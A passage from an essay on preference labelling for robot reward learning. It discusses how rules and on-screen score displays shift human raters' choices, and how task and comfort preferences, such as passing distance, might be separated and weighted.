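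Yet both groups' labels matched their rule about 75% of the time. In the experiment with a second game, regret was rated higher than partial return (6.6 versus 4.8, p < 0.05), but people followed the partial-return rule more often. How easy a rule was to apply seems to have mattered more than whether people thought it was right.

The ratings may be somewhat too high, because the question began by reminding people what the researchers had told them. But they suggest that researchers can't assume raters agree with instructions just because they follow them. This hardly matters if the labels are meant to extend the designer's view. But if the robot is meant to serve the raters, a rule they often reject gives it the wrong goal, and no control pair based on that rule will reveal the problem. Researchers can check for it in a few seconds by asking raters afterwards how often they agreed with the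 instructions.

### A score on the screen

Researchers can also steer raters without giving them any rule. In another experiment with the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some raters numbers next to each path. One group of 39 people saw each path's score (its partial return). A second group of 43 saw its "opportunity cost" (its regret) and the two totals used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw only the paths. Everyone had learned what these numbers meant, but nobody was told to use them when answering the same question: "Which shows better behavior?"

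| Rule | Answers matching it without the display | Answers matching it with the display |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |

Both shifts were significant (p < 0.001). The display brought labels about as close to each rule as full training did in the later experiment. Reward functions learned from these labels also led to near-optimal driving more often than those from the control group, except with the largest sets of partial-return labels, where the control group did equally well.

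The comparison is not quite fair, because the groups labelled different pairs. Pairs in which one van's trip ended early were probably easier to judge, and they made up 46% of the partial-return group's data and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's. This difference can't explain the whole effect. Even if the control group had followed the rule on all of those pairs, giving it the same mix as the other groups would raise its match rate only to about 65% for partial return and 67% for regret.

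At least one of the displays must have changed what people took into account, rather than only saving them some arithmetic and helping them choose what they already wanted. The two rules often favour different paths, and each display moved people towards its own rule.

This makes the human study in *Residual Reward Models* hard to interpret, because its five volunteers were supposed to avoid ties and saw each clip's total reward to use as a tiebreaker. The clips showed a robot arm opening a window, and each training run used 400 labels.

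The researchers argue that the display did not make labellers simply follow the reward function, since most still preferred the lower-scoring clip in comparisons like the one shown in the paper. The reward for this task depends on how far the window is open and how close the gripper is to the handle. It does not penalise clumsy movement, so labellers had a good reason to disagree with its scores.

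That shows the volunteers did not always follow the number, but not how often they did, because the paper doesn't count the choices that went against it and no group labelled the clips without seeing it. The number probably had most influence on close pairs, where the volunteers had no strong view and had to answer anyway. If they were unsure about 30% of pairs and followed the number every time, 120 of the 400 labels in a run would effectively have come from a scripted teacher. The number may also have swayed them on pairs where they did have a view, as it seems to have done in the delivery game.

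The study still allows a reasonable comparison between the new algorithm and PEBBLE, because the labelling interface showed the reward totals for both. It is weaker evidence of how either would perform with raters who see only the robot. A researcher could test this by hiding the totals on a random half of the pairs. To keep the totals as a tiebreaker, the program could reveal them only after a rater answers "equal", and record those labels separately. But a project that needs human preferences usually has no trustworthy reward to display.

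### Does teaching people how to answer change what they want?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer the charge of dictating answers by saying that they don't try to change what people value, only how people turn those values into a choice between two clips. If the algorithm assumes that raters judge by partial return, raters who do so are easier to understand, just as two people communicate better when they use a word in the same sense.

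Their results partly support this. People trained on partial return gave labels that fitted the regret rule worse than the control group's labels did. If the training had only taught them more about the points in the game, their labels should have fitted both rules better, so they had learned a way of choosing. But the experiments can't show whether personal tastes survive such training, because the researchers set the point values, such as one point for a coin, and the participants had no tastes of their own to protect.

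In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of behavioural research to argue that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever seems relevant at that moment. If so, raters may have no existing preference for training to preserve. The researchers accept that people can have stable preferences when the criterion is clear and one option is plainly better, and they worry most about unfamiliar questions and questions of value.

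Giving raters a rule is easy to justify when the task is balancing a pole. Few people have an opinion about whether a spinning pole is better than one that hangs still, and the answer doesn't affect their lives, so the rule doesn't override anyone's judgment. Raters lose nothing by following it, but it helps to let them comment on it because the researcher may have chosen a bad rule.

How close a robot may pass a person is different, because the choice affects that person. Suppose robot A passes someone at 0.4 metres and arrives after 10 seconds, while robot B passes at 1.2 metres and takes 14. A researcher could write the rule "if neither robot touches anyone, the faster one wins". Every careful rater would then choose A, including those who would hate to have a robot pass that close. The labels would be unanimous, and the reward model would learn that 0.4 metres is acceptable.

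An instruction about *how* to judge does less harm. If a clip stops while the robot is still heading straight for someone two metres away, a rater told to judge only what the clip shows may find nothing wrong with it, while one asked about the robot's decision-making may object, even if both dislike close passes equally. The algorithm can still learn about that dislike from clips in which the robot does pass someone, provided it assumes the rule that the rater used, so the reply by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues works for this kind of instruction.

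A researcher can check an instruction by imagining two raters with opposite tastes who both follow it perfectly. If they can still give different labels, the instruction lets them express their preferences. For preferences about passing distance, "Judge only what the clip shows" meets this test and "the faster one wins" does not. The cart-pole rules also fail it, but in that task the designer's preference is the one that matters.

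Leaving out the rule doesn't guarantee a genuine preference, though. Most people have never thought about passing distances in metres, so they may base their answers on the camera angle or the speed of the video. A gap of 0.4 metres can look harmless from high above. Raters still need preparation that shows them how far a metre is on the screen and how fast the robot really moves.

Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference, such as giving the same answer at another time or to an equivalent question, and acting in line with that answer. To test preferences about passing distance, a researcher could repeat some pairs on another day, reword the question, and check whether people step aside when a real robot passes at the distance they chose. The last check matters because raters who consistently misunderstand the task would pass the first two.

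Many robot tasks mix both cases. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that adapt to individual users, treats preferences as separate from the goal. The goal might be to put a mug on the table, and the preference might be to keep the arm and the mug away from part of the table. A researcher can give raters strict rules for the goal and ask an open question about the preference. Coyne similarly recommends splitting a judgement into parts and preparing raters differently for each.

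The parts then have to be put back together, for example as:

r̂ = r̂(task) + w × r̂(distance)

Here w is the weight on distance. Suppose the task reward falls by 1 point per second, and the distance reward scores robot B 2 points higher than robot A. B loses 4 points for its slower trip, so its total reward is higher only if w is above 2. Whoever sets w decides how long a detour the person's comfort is worth. Coyne leaves open who should settle such conflicts. If the same person is waiting for the robot and sharing the corridor with it, the researcher can show them pairs in which keeping farther away takes longer, and learn w from their answers. If they are two different people, the researcher can't settle what one is owed using only the other's labels.
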